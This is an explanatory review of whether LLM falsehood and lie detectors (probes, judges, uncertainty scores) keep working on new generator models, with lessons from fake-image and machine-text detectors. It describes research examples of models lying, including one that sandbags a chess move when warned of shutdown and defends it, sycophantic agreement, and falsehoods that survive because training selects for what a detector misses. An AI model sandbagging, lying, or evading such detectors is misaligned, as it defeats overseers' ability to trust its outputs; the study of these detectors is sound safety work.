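# Do Falsehood Detectors Trained on One Model's Fabrications Catch Other Models' Errors?

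## What falsehood detectors read and how they are tested on other models

A falsehood detector is a classifier that scores a statement or a whole response from a large language model by how likely it is to be false, unsupported or a lie. Its builders usually collect output from a few models, have people or another model label it, and fit the classifier to those labels. Users then run the detector on text from newer models, some of which did not exist when the training text was labelled. The model that wrote the text being scored is called the generator. It is hard to say whether a detector still works on a new generator without knowing what it looks for and what it reads.

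### False, unsupported, or a lie

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) includes examples of two kinds of error. One is a false claim about the world. A user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and a model answers Haruki Murakami, although the winner was Jon Fosse. The other is a misreading of a document. A news article reports that a company's revenue missed analysts' expectations, but the model's summary says it exceeded them. A reader can catch this second error using only the article.

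A statement in a summary can be true even if the source text does not support it. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) counts such statements as errors, along with statements that contradict the source. It gives the example of a passage in which a man can now afford to buy his wife, whose name is Iran, a Nubian goat. A summary that has him buying a goat in Iran contradicts the passage. A summary stating that the Nubian goat is a British breed is true, but the passage does not contain that information.

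The usual word for all of these is hallucination. Liu and colleagues trace it to research on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation extended it to anything the source did not support, and many recent authors use it for any fluent statement that is factually wrong. Liu and colleagues propose that researchers first specify a reference, meaning a body of truth and a rule for which source wins when two conflict. A response then hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false by that reference. In their opening case, the prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, the user asks where he lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no address. That reply is wrong if the reference is the prompt but correct if it is the real world. Two datasets can therefore label the same sentence differently,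 and a detector trained on one may score worse on the other even if it is no worse at detecting errors. In the broad sense that covers all these uses, a hallucination is content that a model states as fact but that is false or not supported by its source, whatever the model "believes".

Whether a statement is a lie also depends on the model's belief and intent. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from the model's belief, with the intent that a receiver accept it as true. It treats the answer a model gives consistently to neutral questions as its belief. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from chess. A model picks the queen move that leads to mate. When it is warned that too high a rating will bring permanent shutdown, it picks a bishop move in the same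 position, and stands by that move when a user asks whether it was the best available.

Taken literally, Ren and colleagues' definition of a lie would include a true statement that the model believes is false. Hopkins and colleagues also require the statement to be false, which suits a falsehood detector better. Under their definition, a model lies when it makes a false statement but gives the true answer to a neutral question. A lie and an honest mistake can have identical wording, so a detector must use something other than whether the sentence is true to tell them apart.

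Errors also differ in origin. A natural error is a falsehood that a model produces while doing its ordinary task. CH-Wang and colleagues had the model Llama 2 summarise a news story that forecast six to nine hurricanes, and it wrote "six to 11". A planted error is made on purpose for a dataset, by editing a true text or instructing a model to fabricate. The same team planted some errors by keeping a correct reply, which called Elvis one of the most famous musicians of the century, and changing the source to describe him as one of the least known. Papers often call natural errors "organic" and planted ones "synthetic". *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) adds a class in between for real model errors that researchers provoked, for instance by withholding the document needed to answer a question. Planting lets a dataset's builder choose the number and type of errors, but the errors then contain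 traces of the procedure that made them.

### What a detector reads

The most direct method checks the finished text against evidence. Some systems split a response into separate claims, search for documents on each, and judge whether the documents support it. If the user supplied the document, an entailment model (a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another) can compare the two, or a trained classifier can mark the unsupported words. These methods work on text from any generator, but they can be slow. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) note in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that one sentence may yield tens of claims, each needing several searches.

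A prompted judge is a language model that is simply asked for a judgment, and the question can take different forms. Hopkins and colleagues asked models whether they had lied, and also presented the conversation to them as another assistant's transcript and asked for a score from 1 to 100. Without a search tool or a supplied document, a judge can rely only on what it learned in training.

Other detectors look for signs that the generator was guessing. If a user asks it the Nobel question ten times, ten answers of "Jon Fosse" suggest knowledge, while five different novelists, each named twice, suggest invention. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests 16 detectors under one protocol, describes two well-known versions. SelfCheckGPT tests whether the extra samples support or contradict the main response. Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and measures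 their spread as −Σ q ln q, where q is the share of probability in each group. It is 0 if all ten samples agree and ln 5, or about 1.61, if they form five equal groups. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, neither method will find any disagreement.

Token probabilities provide the same sort of signal with less computation, because they require only one response. At each step, the generator assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability of the tokens it used. It is 2 if each of those tokens had probability 0.5, and 10 if each had probability 0.1. Token entropy measures how evenly the probability was spread over the possible tokens. Neither measure separates uncertainty about a fact from uncertainty about how to phrase it, and a company that sells access to a closed model may not disclose the probabilities.

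The remaining detectors look inside a model. As a model processes text, every layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, known as activations or hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that reads those lists, and in most cases it is linear:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for one token at one chosen layer, and w is a list of weights of the same length, learned from labelled examples. The product w·h multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bias b, a single number also learned in training, is added to that sum. The function sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) then converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, so p can represent the probability that the token belongs to a falsehood. A total of 0 gives 0.5 and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. Obeso and colleagues apply the formula to the generator's own activations, about 95% of the way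 through its layers, and score a name or a date by the highest p among its tokens. This probe leaves the model unchanged, but they also train a second type that makes small adjustments to the model.

The formula can be applied even if the model supplying h did not write the text. Activations depend on the tokens and the model that processes them, so anyone with a model's weights can reconstruct its activations by feeding it the finished prompt and response, as CH-Wang and colleagues note. Feeding the same text to a different model yields that model's activations. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) call this second model the observer. Their observer processes the source passages, the question and the response in one pass without generating any text. They average its activations over the response tokens at a middle layer and apply the same formula to the average.

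Unlike a probe on the generator, an observer can judge the output of a closed model. Belikova and Rykov caution against treating the two as equivalent, since the observer replaces the generator's internal signal with another model's. The observer's activations may well reflect that a claim contradicts a document, but they contain no record of what the generator computed while writing. This matters for lies, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the generator itself would have answered. Researchers still use most of the same families of detectors on lies. The UK government's AI Security Institute describes tests of a judge that reads a model's written reasoning, a classifier on token probabilities, and two activation probes.

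### What the scores mean

All these detectors can produce a number, and a threshold turns the number into a verdict. The scores below are made up.

| Statement | Actually | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | False | 0.92 |
| 2 | True | 0.80 |
| 3 | False | 0.71 |
| 4 | True | 0.45 |
| 5 | False | 0.38 |
| 6 | True | 0.30 |
| 7 | True | 0.22 |
| 8 | True | 0.10 |

Three of the eight statements are false, a base rate of 37.5%. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags statements 1, 2 and 3. Recall is the share of false statements it flags, here two of three, or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of true statements it flags, here one of five, or 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises recall to 100% and the false positive rate to 40%. Altuncu, Franqueira and Li (2024), in *Deepfake*, define the same quantities for detectors of fake images and video.

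AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random false item scores above a random true one. The table has 3 × 5 = 15 pairs of one false and one true statement. Statement 1 outscores all five true statements, statement 3 outscores four and statement 5 outscores three, which makes 12 of 15, or an AUROC of 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. A figure below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank true items above false ones, which can happen when the test data differ from its training data.

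Hopkins and colleagues prefer AUROC to accuracy because a badly chosen threshold can make a good ranking look poor. Anyone who deploys a detector still has to choose a threshold, though. If every score in the table were half as large on a new generator, the AUROC would still be 0.80, but the detector would catch nothing at a threshold of 0.5.

A low base rate of false statements can also make a deployed detector's alarms unreliable. If the detector with 67% recall and a 20% false positive rate is run on 1,000 statements from a generator that is wrong 5% of the time, it flags about 33 of the 50 false statements and 190 of the 950 true ones. About 15% of its alarms are then right, compared with two in three in the table. Error rates can realistically differ this much between generators. Rathmayr and colleagues use RAGTruth, a collection of responses written from supplied documents. In its test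 portion, the share of responses with unsupported content ranges from 9.3% for GPT-4 to more than half for Mistral-7B.

Rathmayr and colleagues warn that pooling such generators can also make a detector look better than it is. A detector that recognises only which model wrote a text might give a falsehood score of 0.9 to everything from a model that is wrong half the time, and 0.1 to everything from a model that is wrong a tenth of the time. It would do no better than chance within either model's output, but its AUROC on an equal mixture of the two would be about 0.74, counting ties as half. Separate results for each generator are therefore more informative than one pooled figure.

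### Two meanings of "trained on A, tested on B"

A held-out generator test uses output from a model that contributed nothing to the detector's training data. This definition is straightforward for a detector that reads finished text. Perplexity and semantic entropy have no trained weights, so only a threshold can carry over from one generator to another. For probes, "trained on model A, tested on model B" can refer to either of two different experiments.

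In one of them A reads B's text. The probe stays attached to A, and A's activations go into the formula both in training and in testing:

p = sigmoid(w_A · h_A(text by B) + b_A)

Only the text is new, and A is serving as an observer. Obeso and colleagues ran this experiment by training a probe on each of five models and testing it on what the other four had written. In the other experiment the probe's weights leave A, and the experimenter applies them to B's activations:

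p = sigmoid(w_A · h_B(text by B) + b_A)

This is much more demanding, because the two models' activations must first be translated into a comparable form. The lists of activations may differ in length, and among the observers that Rathmayr and colleagues use, they range from 2,048 to 5,120 numbers. Even when the lengths match, there is no reason to expect the hundredth number in A to stand for the same thing as the hundredth number in B. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem under the name cross-model hallucination detection. It formally defines the detector as taking a question, an answer and the target model itself, whereas an observer probe needs only the target model's text. It maps the activations of all the models into a shared space before classifying them.

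A probe's weights may thus fail to transfer to another model even when the probe can detect falsehoods in that model's text. Much of the apparent conflict between studies comes from confusing these two kinds of transfer. The confusion can also lead specialists to miss earlier work. In 2026, Rathmayr and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier probe on a model that had not generated the response, although Obeso and colleagues had tested one in 2025.

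Four things can change between a detector's training and its use. The text may come from a different model. The errors may be natural, whereas the training errors were planted. The lies may be of a new kind, as when a detector trained on models that hide their chess skill is used on one that agrees with a user's mistaken opinion. Any of these three changes can expose a shortcut, a clue such as length that correlated with the label in the training data but has no necessary connection to it. The fourth change is selection pressure. When training or filtering favours responses that a detector accepts, the falsehoods that remain are disproportionately those it scores as true. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) examines a scheme that runs a lie detector over responses while people label them for training a model.

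## Three views on whether detectors carry over

Researchers disagree about how much of its accuracy a detector keeps under these four changes. On the shared-signal view, falsehood produces a signal inside models that does not depend on who wrote the text, so a detector that picks up this signal should work widely. On the shortcut view, a detector mostly learns how its training falsehoods were produced, and it fails when the method changes. On the matching view, there is no general answer, and each detector should be fitted to one target. Researchers mostly state these views briefly while interpreting an experiment, so readers have to gather the premises from several papers.

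### A signal that models share

The shared-signal argument has three premises:

1. A model predicts text better if it keeps track of whether earlier statements were true, so training gives capable models an internal mark of falsehood.
2. A model produces the mark by comparing a statement with what it has learned about the world, and it can do this with text it did not write.
3. Models trained on similar text learn similar facts and represent them similarly.

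If all three hold, a capable reader should recognise a fabricated name whichever model made it up.

The first premise goes back to Azaria and Mitchell (2023), who argued in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* that a language model needs "some internal notion as to whether a sentence is true or false" to predict what comes next. For example, "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by a remark that this is an old misconception, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be followed by a sentence about the other planets.

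One proposed reason a model might write a falsehood it can recognise is that it commits to one token at a time. "Pluto is the" continues naturally with "smallest", because Pluto was once classed as the smallest planet. After that word, a correct ending is hard to find. GPT-4 wrote that Pluto is the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, when it is the second largest. The model may be able to recognise the mistake only once the sentence is complete.

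Azaria and Mitchell wrote 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network to tell true sentences from false ones using a language model's activations on five topics, then tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking a model directly, with a few worked examples, never got above 56%.

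Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for something simpler, a single truth direction in the activations of Llama 2 models. One of their methods averages the activations over true statements and over false ones and takes the difference:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

A probe gives a new statement with activations h the score θ·h. Probes fitted to comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and to a matching set with "smaller", sorted statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" with more than 95% accuracy in the two larger models. As a check, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on the wording alone. This classifier scored 0.49 on the Spanish statements, compared with 0.97 for the published probes, so overlap in wording does not explain the transfer.

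The direction also captured more than how probable the text was. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 gives France a higher probability than any other country, even though it makes the sentence false. On datasets of this kind, probes that Marks and Tegmark trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance at separating true from false statements. Adding the truth direction to the activations for a false statement also made the model more likely to call the statement true. However, Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that they could not separate "true" from "commonly believed".

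A mechanism for the second premise comes from Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They suggest that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false near false. In a collection of news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods fell at random. They then built a toy training set in which each example names two subjects and gives an attribute of each. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A network that works out from the first attribute which kind of example it is reading can predict the second one better. When there are very many possible attributes, the average saving is

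H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit if half the examples are truthful and about 0.08 bits if 99% are. Their small networks first memorised the facts and later learned to separate true examples from false ones along a linear boundary. The network they analysed in detail did this by comparing the attribute it had memorised with the one in its input.

That comparison doesn't depend on who wrote the text, so the mechanism fits the shared-signal view. But "true" in the toy setting means the attribute that most often accompanied a subject in training, so a popular misconception would count as true. The comparison also can't be made for subjects the reader has learned nothing about.

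The third premise is the most contested. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks are converging on one statistical model of reality. They compared which items different networks place close together, and found that more capable vision models agreed more with one another and that better language models agreed more with vision models. They argue that this happens partly because fewer internal representations work for many tasks than for only a few.

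Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of this convergence was an artefact. Wider networks look more similar by chance, and searching more pairs of layers also makes a close match more likely by chance. When they corrected for both effects, the trend in measures of overall similarity largely disappeared. Different networks still placed the same items near each other, but the distances between those items did not match.

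This correction weakens the shared-signal view less than it might seem to, because an observer does not need the same geometry as the generator. A shared geometry is necessary only for moving a probe's weights from one model to another.

Obeso and colleagues are the main recent proponents of the view that detectors carry over. Their probes flagged other models' fabrications almost as well as those of the model each probe was attached to, and they infer that the probes mostly capture "model-agnostic features of factuality". Probes trained on invented names, dates and citations also picked out wrong answers to mathematics problems, which suggests that they detect more than the kinds of error they were trained on. These results are fairly strong evidence that the probes work across models, but weaker evidence that they detect factuality. All the models answered prompts from the same collections,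 and the same procedure was used to label their answers. Probes that detected a habit common to all the models, such as a particular way of writing invented citations, would have carried over just as well.

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) extends the view to lies and reports a "partly universal linear geometry of deception" in small models from different families. The prompts asked for most of the lies in the experiments. In the test of transfer between subjects, every lie came from the same role-play template, and Nyoma says the probe may have learned the template.

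### Traces of the method

According to the shortcut view, training rewards a classifier for using any feature that separates true examples from false ones, whether or not that feature is truth itself. The method used to produce the false examples usually creates other such features, and they are often easier to learn than truth. A test set produced in the same way contains them too, so a classifier can score well by relying on them instead of truth.

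Marks and Tegmark describe a case that shows how this can happen even with careful data. The true statement "The city of Paris is in France" names a closely associated city and country, and the false "The city of Paris is in Japan" does not. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, let c be +1 for a close association and −1 otherwise, and suppose a probe computes

score = a·t + b·c

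On these statements c always equals t, so the score is (a + b)·t. A probe with a = 3 and b = 1 and one with a = 1 and b = 3 both give 4t and sort every statement correctly, so the data can't be used to tell them apart. When the statements are negated, c equals −t and the score becomes (a − b)·t. For example, "The city of Paris is not in France" is false but still pairs a closely associated city and country. On negated statements, the first probe gives 2t and is still always right, while the second gives −2t and is always wrong. Which probe training produces depends largely on how strongly each feature shows up in the activations.

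Marks and Tegmark report that Levinstein and Herrmann found a failure like this in Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers, which did not work on statements containing "not". *How High Is 0.6?* reports a similar result for number comparisons, using probes trained only on "larger" statements and tested on "smaller" ones. A classifier given only the wording got every statement wrong, because a large first number goes with truth in the training set and with falsehood in the test set. The published probe did nearly as badly on the 13-billion-parameter model, scoring 0.07, and scored 0.55 on the 70-billion-parameter model.

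Planted errors carry traces of how they were made. Azaria and Mitchell made most of their false statements by taking a value from another row of a table, which yields sentences like "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". A capable model is unlikely to make that mistake unprompted. A probe could do well on such data by detecting that two things do not belong together, and still miss a date that is off by one year.

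Hopkins and colleagues make the case for lies. They trained models to say whether a transcript contained a lie, and concluded that the models learned "surface level features instead of a deeper concept of deceit". They offer three possible reasons:

- A model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In one of their settings, earlier examples mark each correct option with a star, and then a star appears on a wrong option. The model picks it and gives a reason based on the content of the question. If the process that writes the reason has no information about the star, the model is hiding nothing that a detector could find.
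- Some labelled lies may be reflexes. A model with low confidence may agree with a user because of how the question was framed, without any aim to mislead.
- A role may change what the model believes. A model playing a company's spokesperson may hold different beliefs about a product recall for as long as it plays the part, in which case the label "lie" is wrong.

In each case, a detector can still do well in its training setting by learning to recognize agreement in sycophancy, where a model sides with a mistaken user, and denials of ability in sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do. In the researchers' tests, surface resemblance between two settings predicted transfer better than their own categories of lie did.

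However, the first and third of these explanations imply that some of the labelled lies were not lies. To that extent, the detectors' failure is weak evidence about whether real lies share a signal.

Other work suggests that truth probes are fragile. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests classifiers on statements and altered versions of them, and argues that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that truth directions appear in earlier layers for factual statements and in later layers for reasoning. Instructing the model to judge correctness also changed the directions and how well probes generalised. A probe trained on one layer with one prompt may therefore miss a signal that is still present elsewhere in the model.

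Defenders of a shared signal reply that a probe can fail to transfer even if the signal exists. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements almost entirely missed sycophantic lies, but that a single probe trained on every kind of falsehood they studied did well on each. They conclude that models contain both general and narrow truth directions, and that a probe fitted to one kind of falsehood may pick up a mixture of the two. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) similarly calls the failure to transfer between datasets "one of orientation, not of absence". Training on more than one dataset improved transfer in all five instruction-tuned models it tested, but barely helped in older GPT-2 models.

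The remedy fits the equation above. If the training set includes negated statements, only a probe with a > b classifies every statement correctly. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this remedy on a large scale in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024). A probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was 82% accurate on that dataset but averaged 54% on others. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy to about 70% on kinds of task the probe had not seen, and the variety of the datasets mattered more than their size.

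For someone deploying a detector, then, the existence of a general direction is not enough. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples of every kind of falsehood they tested it on, but nobody has examples of a lie they did not foresee. The practical disagreement is over whether training data that developers can realistically collect can identify the general direction in advance. Varied training data helped Liu, Chen and colleagues detect factual errors, but it did not help Hopkins and colleagues detect lies.

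### Matching a detector to its target

According to the matching view, detectors learn something narrow, so users should choose what that is. In one version, they choose based on the threat. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, advise organisations to define the deception they fear and deploy a suitable probe "rather than seeking a universal deception detector". They argue that deception covers several different things, that a probe works better when it is built to detect one of them, and that organisations can say which one worries them most.

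The probes are trained on pairs of instructions. The model processes the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive, and the probe learns to tell the two cases apart. The last five tokens are left out, so the probe gets "The blue whale is the..." without the word that makes the statement true or false, and has to rely on the intention that the instruction set up. Changing the instruction altered a probe's performance far more than changing the facts did, so each of 16 types of deception, including evasion, concealment and forgery, has its own instructions.

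One of their examples shows how a mismatch can cause a false alarm. A model playing a Boeing spokesperson was asked whether the company knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, and it answered truthfully. The general probe flagged the answer as deceptive, perhaps because a spokesperson in that position would be expected to lie. The probe built from instructions about overt lies scored it as honest.

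Natarajan and colleagues concede that several probes did well on types of deception other than those they were built for, which suggests that the probes partly detect a shared signal of deceptive intent. Their recommendation also depends on knowing which type of deception to expect. An organisation that matches its probe to concealment has no particular reason to expect it to catch a kind of lie that nobody anticipated.

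The other version matches by evidence. Rathmayr and colleagues write that "the generator enters only through the text it already produced". They ask whether the supplied documents support a response. A detector that reads both the documents and the response has all the information needed to judge that, so changing the generator should matter little. Changing the task or format may matter more, and they advise training on labelled examples from the setting where the detector will run.

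This version is independent because it addresses a narrower question. It cannot show that a supplied document is wrong, and it cannot detect whether a model is hiding its skill at chess, because no document records that. The probe is also tied to one observer model, since Rathmayr and colleagues do not expect it to work on another observer's activations.

The matching view is hard to refute if its holders can decide what counts as a match after seeing the scores, so a test of it has to specify the match beforehand. Natarajan and colleagues got their largest gains by picking the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. In another test, they named the type of deception beforehand, and the matched probe usually beat the general one but was often not the best available.

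### What the views predict

Most of the predictions below are inferred from each view's premises, and the holders of the views have not published them in this form. The views are hard to tell apart when only the generator changes. If the prompts and labelling stay the same, the shortcuts are still there, so the shortcut view also predicts a small loss in performance. Replacing planted errors with natural ones, or one kind of lie with another, separates the views better.

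Selection pressure has different effects under each view. If a detector picks up a real mark of falsehood, the falsehoods it misses should mostly be ones the reading model does not represent as false. If it relies on a shortcut, a generator can drop the clue that the detector uses and keep the falsehood. A detector that compares a response with a document falls in between, because rewording alone should not remove a contradiction, but selection will still favour contradictions the detector tends to miss.

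| Change | Shared-signal view | Shortcut view | Matching view |
|---|---|---|---|
| New generator | Small loss, provided the reading model knows the relevant facts | Small loss if prompts and labelling stay the same, large loss if style or format changes too | Small loss for detectors that read the response alongside its evidence, if the task stays the same |
| Natural errors instead of planted ones | Moderate loss at most, since both kinds are false | Large loss, because the traces of planting are gone | Loss depends on how closely the planted errors resemble the natural ones in the target setting |
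| New kind of lie | Some transfer to every kind, and more with varied training data | Transfer only between settings that look alike | Good results for the kind the builders aimed at, unreliable results for others |
| Selection for falsehoods that pass | Gradual loss, mostly on facts the reading model does not know | Rapid loss, because generators can drop the clue and keep the falsehood | Slower loss where the detector checks outside evidence, faster loss where it reads style |

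## How detectors of fake images and machine-written text fare on new generators

Researchers who build fake-image detectors have dealt with new generators for longer than those who build falsehood detectors, and they have run more controlled tests. Their detectors are classifiers that separate photographs from model-generated images, and other researchers have built similar classifiers to separate human writing from machine writing. Results from both fields can be used to test the shortcut view, although they apply only partly to falsehoods.

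### How a file format can stand in for the answer

Suppose a dataset contains photographs saved as JPEG files and generated images saved as PNG files. JPEG compression discards fine detail in each block of eight by eight pixels, which leaves a faint pattern, while PNG compression discards nothing. The pattern separates the two groups almost perfectly, and it may be easier to learn than the flaws left by the generator. The same difference appears in test images from the dataset, so a classifier that relies on it gets a high score. On images from elsewhere, the classifier may accept a generated image saved as a JPEG as a photograph, or flag an uncompressed photograph as fake.

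In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of one problem, shortcut learning. They pointed to related problems in comparative psychology, education and linguistics. For instance, a pupil who memorises past exam answers may do well until the questions change.

In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) listed six datasets for detecting generated images. In all six, the photographs came wholly or mostly from JPEG files, while the generated images were PNG files. The researchers trained a standard image classifier, ResNet50, on GenImage, which combines photographs from ImageNet with the output of eight generators. When they compressed the generated test images even lightly, accuracy fell sharply because the classifier began to accept those images as photographs.

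That result could also arise because compression destroys the generator's own traces. To rule this out, Grommelt and colleagues compressed photographs of faces, which contain no such traces, by increasing amounts. A classifier trained on images from the generator Midjourney correctly classified 80.5% of the uncompressed photographs as real. This rose to 94.8% at JPEG quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. Compression alone therefore made the classifier more likely to label a photograph real. The classifier had probably learned to use other cues as well, because it labelled about four in five photographs real before they were compressed.

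Image size was a second shortcut. Each generator in GenImage produces images of one fixed size, such as 256 by 256 pixels, while most of the photographs are around 450 by 450. ResNet50 shrinks every image to 224 by 224, which leaves stronger traces in the photographs because they are shrunk more. Grommelt and colleagues found that their classifiers did worse on photographs close in size to the generated images used in training. When they removed both biases from the training data, average accuracy across generators rose by more than 11 percentage points. The shortcuts had inflated scores on familiar data and kept the classifiers from learning features that work on other generators.

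### From one generator to many

The early results were encouraging. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, trained a classifier on images from one generator, ProGAN, and tested it on images from ten others. Like ProGAN, five of the ten were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns by trying to fool a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. Earlier researchers had found that classifiers trained on one GAN often did little better than chance on another.

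Wang and colleagues used 720,000 training images, half of them real, and randomly blurred or compressed many of them. They measured average precision, which scores how well a classifier ranks fake images above real ones, without setting a threshold. With equal numbers of real and fake images, guessing scores about 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%. Their classifier scored 98.5% on StyleGAN, 88.2% on BigGAN and 98.1% on GauGAN. When trained without the blurring and compression, it scored only 72.2% on BigGAN and 67.0% on GauGAN. Training on more kinds of object also helped, raising average precision over all 11 generators from 81.3% with two kinds to 91.4% with 16.

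The classifier's two weak results were 63.9% on a model that sharpens low-resolution images and 66.3% on face swaps. A version trained without blurring or compression had scored above 93% on both. Training on blurred images probably led the classifier to ignore the fine detail that distinguished these fakes from real images. Adding blurring and compression to the training data therefore improved detection on some unseen generators and worsened it on others.

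Wang and colleagues suggested that the generators shared systematic flaws. All 11 enlarge a small grid of numbers into a full image through repeated convolutions, which combine neighbouring values, and this process can leave regular patterns. The detector may also have used traces of JPEG compression to recognise real photographs, since Grommelt and colleagues list this dataset as biased. Most of its photographs had once been JPEG files, and saving them again as PNG does not remove JPEG's block pattern. Randomly compressing both real and fake images would have made that pattern a less useful clue, which may partly explain why compression helped so much.

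Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring (2020), in *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios*, tested detectors of fake faces on unseen generators, on unseen datasets and after common image edits, and concluded that they were not yet robust enough for practical use. Diffusion models, which create images by removing random noise step by step, then replaced GANs as the main image generators. They leave different traces, which tend to be more specific to each model. Grommelt and colleagues reproduced the standard GenImage results and found near-perfect accuracy when training and test images came from the same generator, but poor accuracy for many pairs of different generators.

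In *SciFigDetect*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used Wang and colleagues' classifier as a baseline on scientific figures. It accepted 99.6% of the real figures but flagged only 2.7% of the generated ones. None of the nine existing detectors tested flagged more than about 15% of the generated figures.

### Recent results on figures and text

Hu and colleagues also retrained the nine detectors on figures, a cleaner test of a change of generator. They collected 72,965 figures from published papers and had two image models, Nano Banana Pro and GPT-image-1.5, draw new versions with the same content. They converted every image to PNG, matched the sizes within each pair and kept all figures from one paper in the same part of the data, so file format, size and subject could reveal little about whether a figure was original or generated.

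Effort, a detector that adapts a large pretrained image model, failed most clearly. NPR, which uses relationships between neighbouring pixels, transferred better but had a drawback.

| Detector | Generated figures used in training | Real figures accepted | Nano Banana figures flagged | GPT-image figures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Nano Banana | 99.72% | 97.57% | 28.40% |
| Effort | GPT-image | 99.92% | 51.95% | 98.99% |
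| Effort | Both | 98.30% | 92.63% | 95.81% |
| NPR | Nano Banana | 65.80% | 98.93% | 87.69% |

The first detector in the table raised almost no false alarms, so a user might conclude that it was working well, but it missed more than two-thirds of the figures from the other generator. NPR caught most of those figures but also flagged about a third of the real ones as fake. Averaged over all nine detectors, training on Nano Banana figures gave 83.3% recall on Nano Banana figures and 48.7% on GPT-image figures. Training on GPT-image figures gave 87.5% recall on GPT-image figures and 26.1% on Nano Banana figures. All these results used a threshold of 0.5. A different threshold might catch some of the missed figures, but a user would need labelled examples from the new generator to choose it.

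Results on text are more mixed. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on measurable features of writing, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and number of paragraphs, using two public collections, PAN and COLING. They tested the best classifier from each collection on text from three models released after both collections were complete. The PAN classifier missed 23.25% of GPT-5.2's texts, but only 0.76% of DeepSeek V3.2's and 0.43% of Gemini 3 Pro's. The COLING classifier missed 3.42% of GPT-5.2's texts and 3.51% of DeepSeek's, but 18.40% of Gemini's. No model was hard for both classifiers, which suggests that detection depended more on how well the training data matched the generator than on whether any one model wrote like a human.

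These miss rates don't measure false alarms, because the test contained no human writing. A program that labeled every text machine-written would have had a miss rate of zero. The COLING classifier was closer to such a program than a reader would infer from its miss rates, since on its own benchmark it wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts (74%).

Pudasaini and colleagues traced many of these errors to the number of paragraphs. The machine-written texts that the classifier caught had a median of one paragraph, as did the human texts it wrongly flagged. The human texts it correctly accepted had a median of 17. Paragraph breaks depend on a website's layout and on how a researcher extracts the text, so their role here is similar to that of JPEG compression in photographs.

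Detectors sometimes lose little accuracy when the generator changes. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained detectors on HC3, a collection of questions with one human and one ChatGPT answer each. They matched the lengths of human and machine answers to within 20% so that detectors could not rely on models' tendency to write longer answers. They had five small open models, with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters, answer questions from the same collection. A detector built on the language model RoBERTa kept an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.993 on all five. The study did not include any of the large commercial models, so the result is good evidence of transfer only between fairly similar models.

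The result also depended on the detector. When Baidya and colleagues gave simpler classifiers a numerical summary of each text, one trained on Llama 2 scored 0.992 on that model and 0.818 on Llama 3.1. Greater differences between generators did not predict larger drops in score. Drops tended to be larger for models whose text was closer to ChatGPT's, by three measures of distance between a neural network's representations of the text, though only one of the six correlations was statistically significant.

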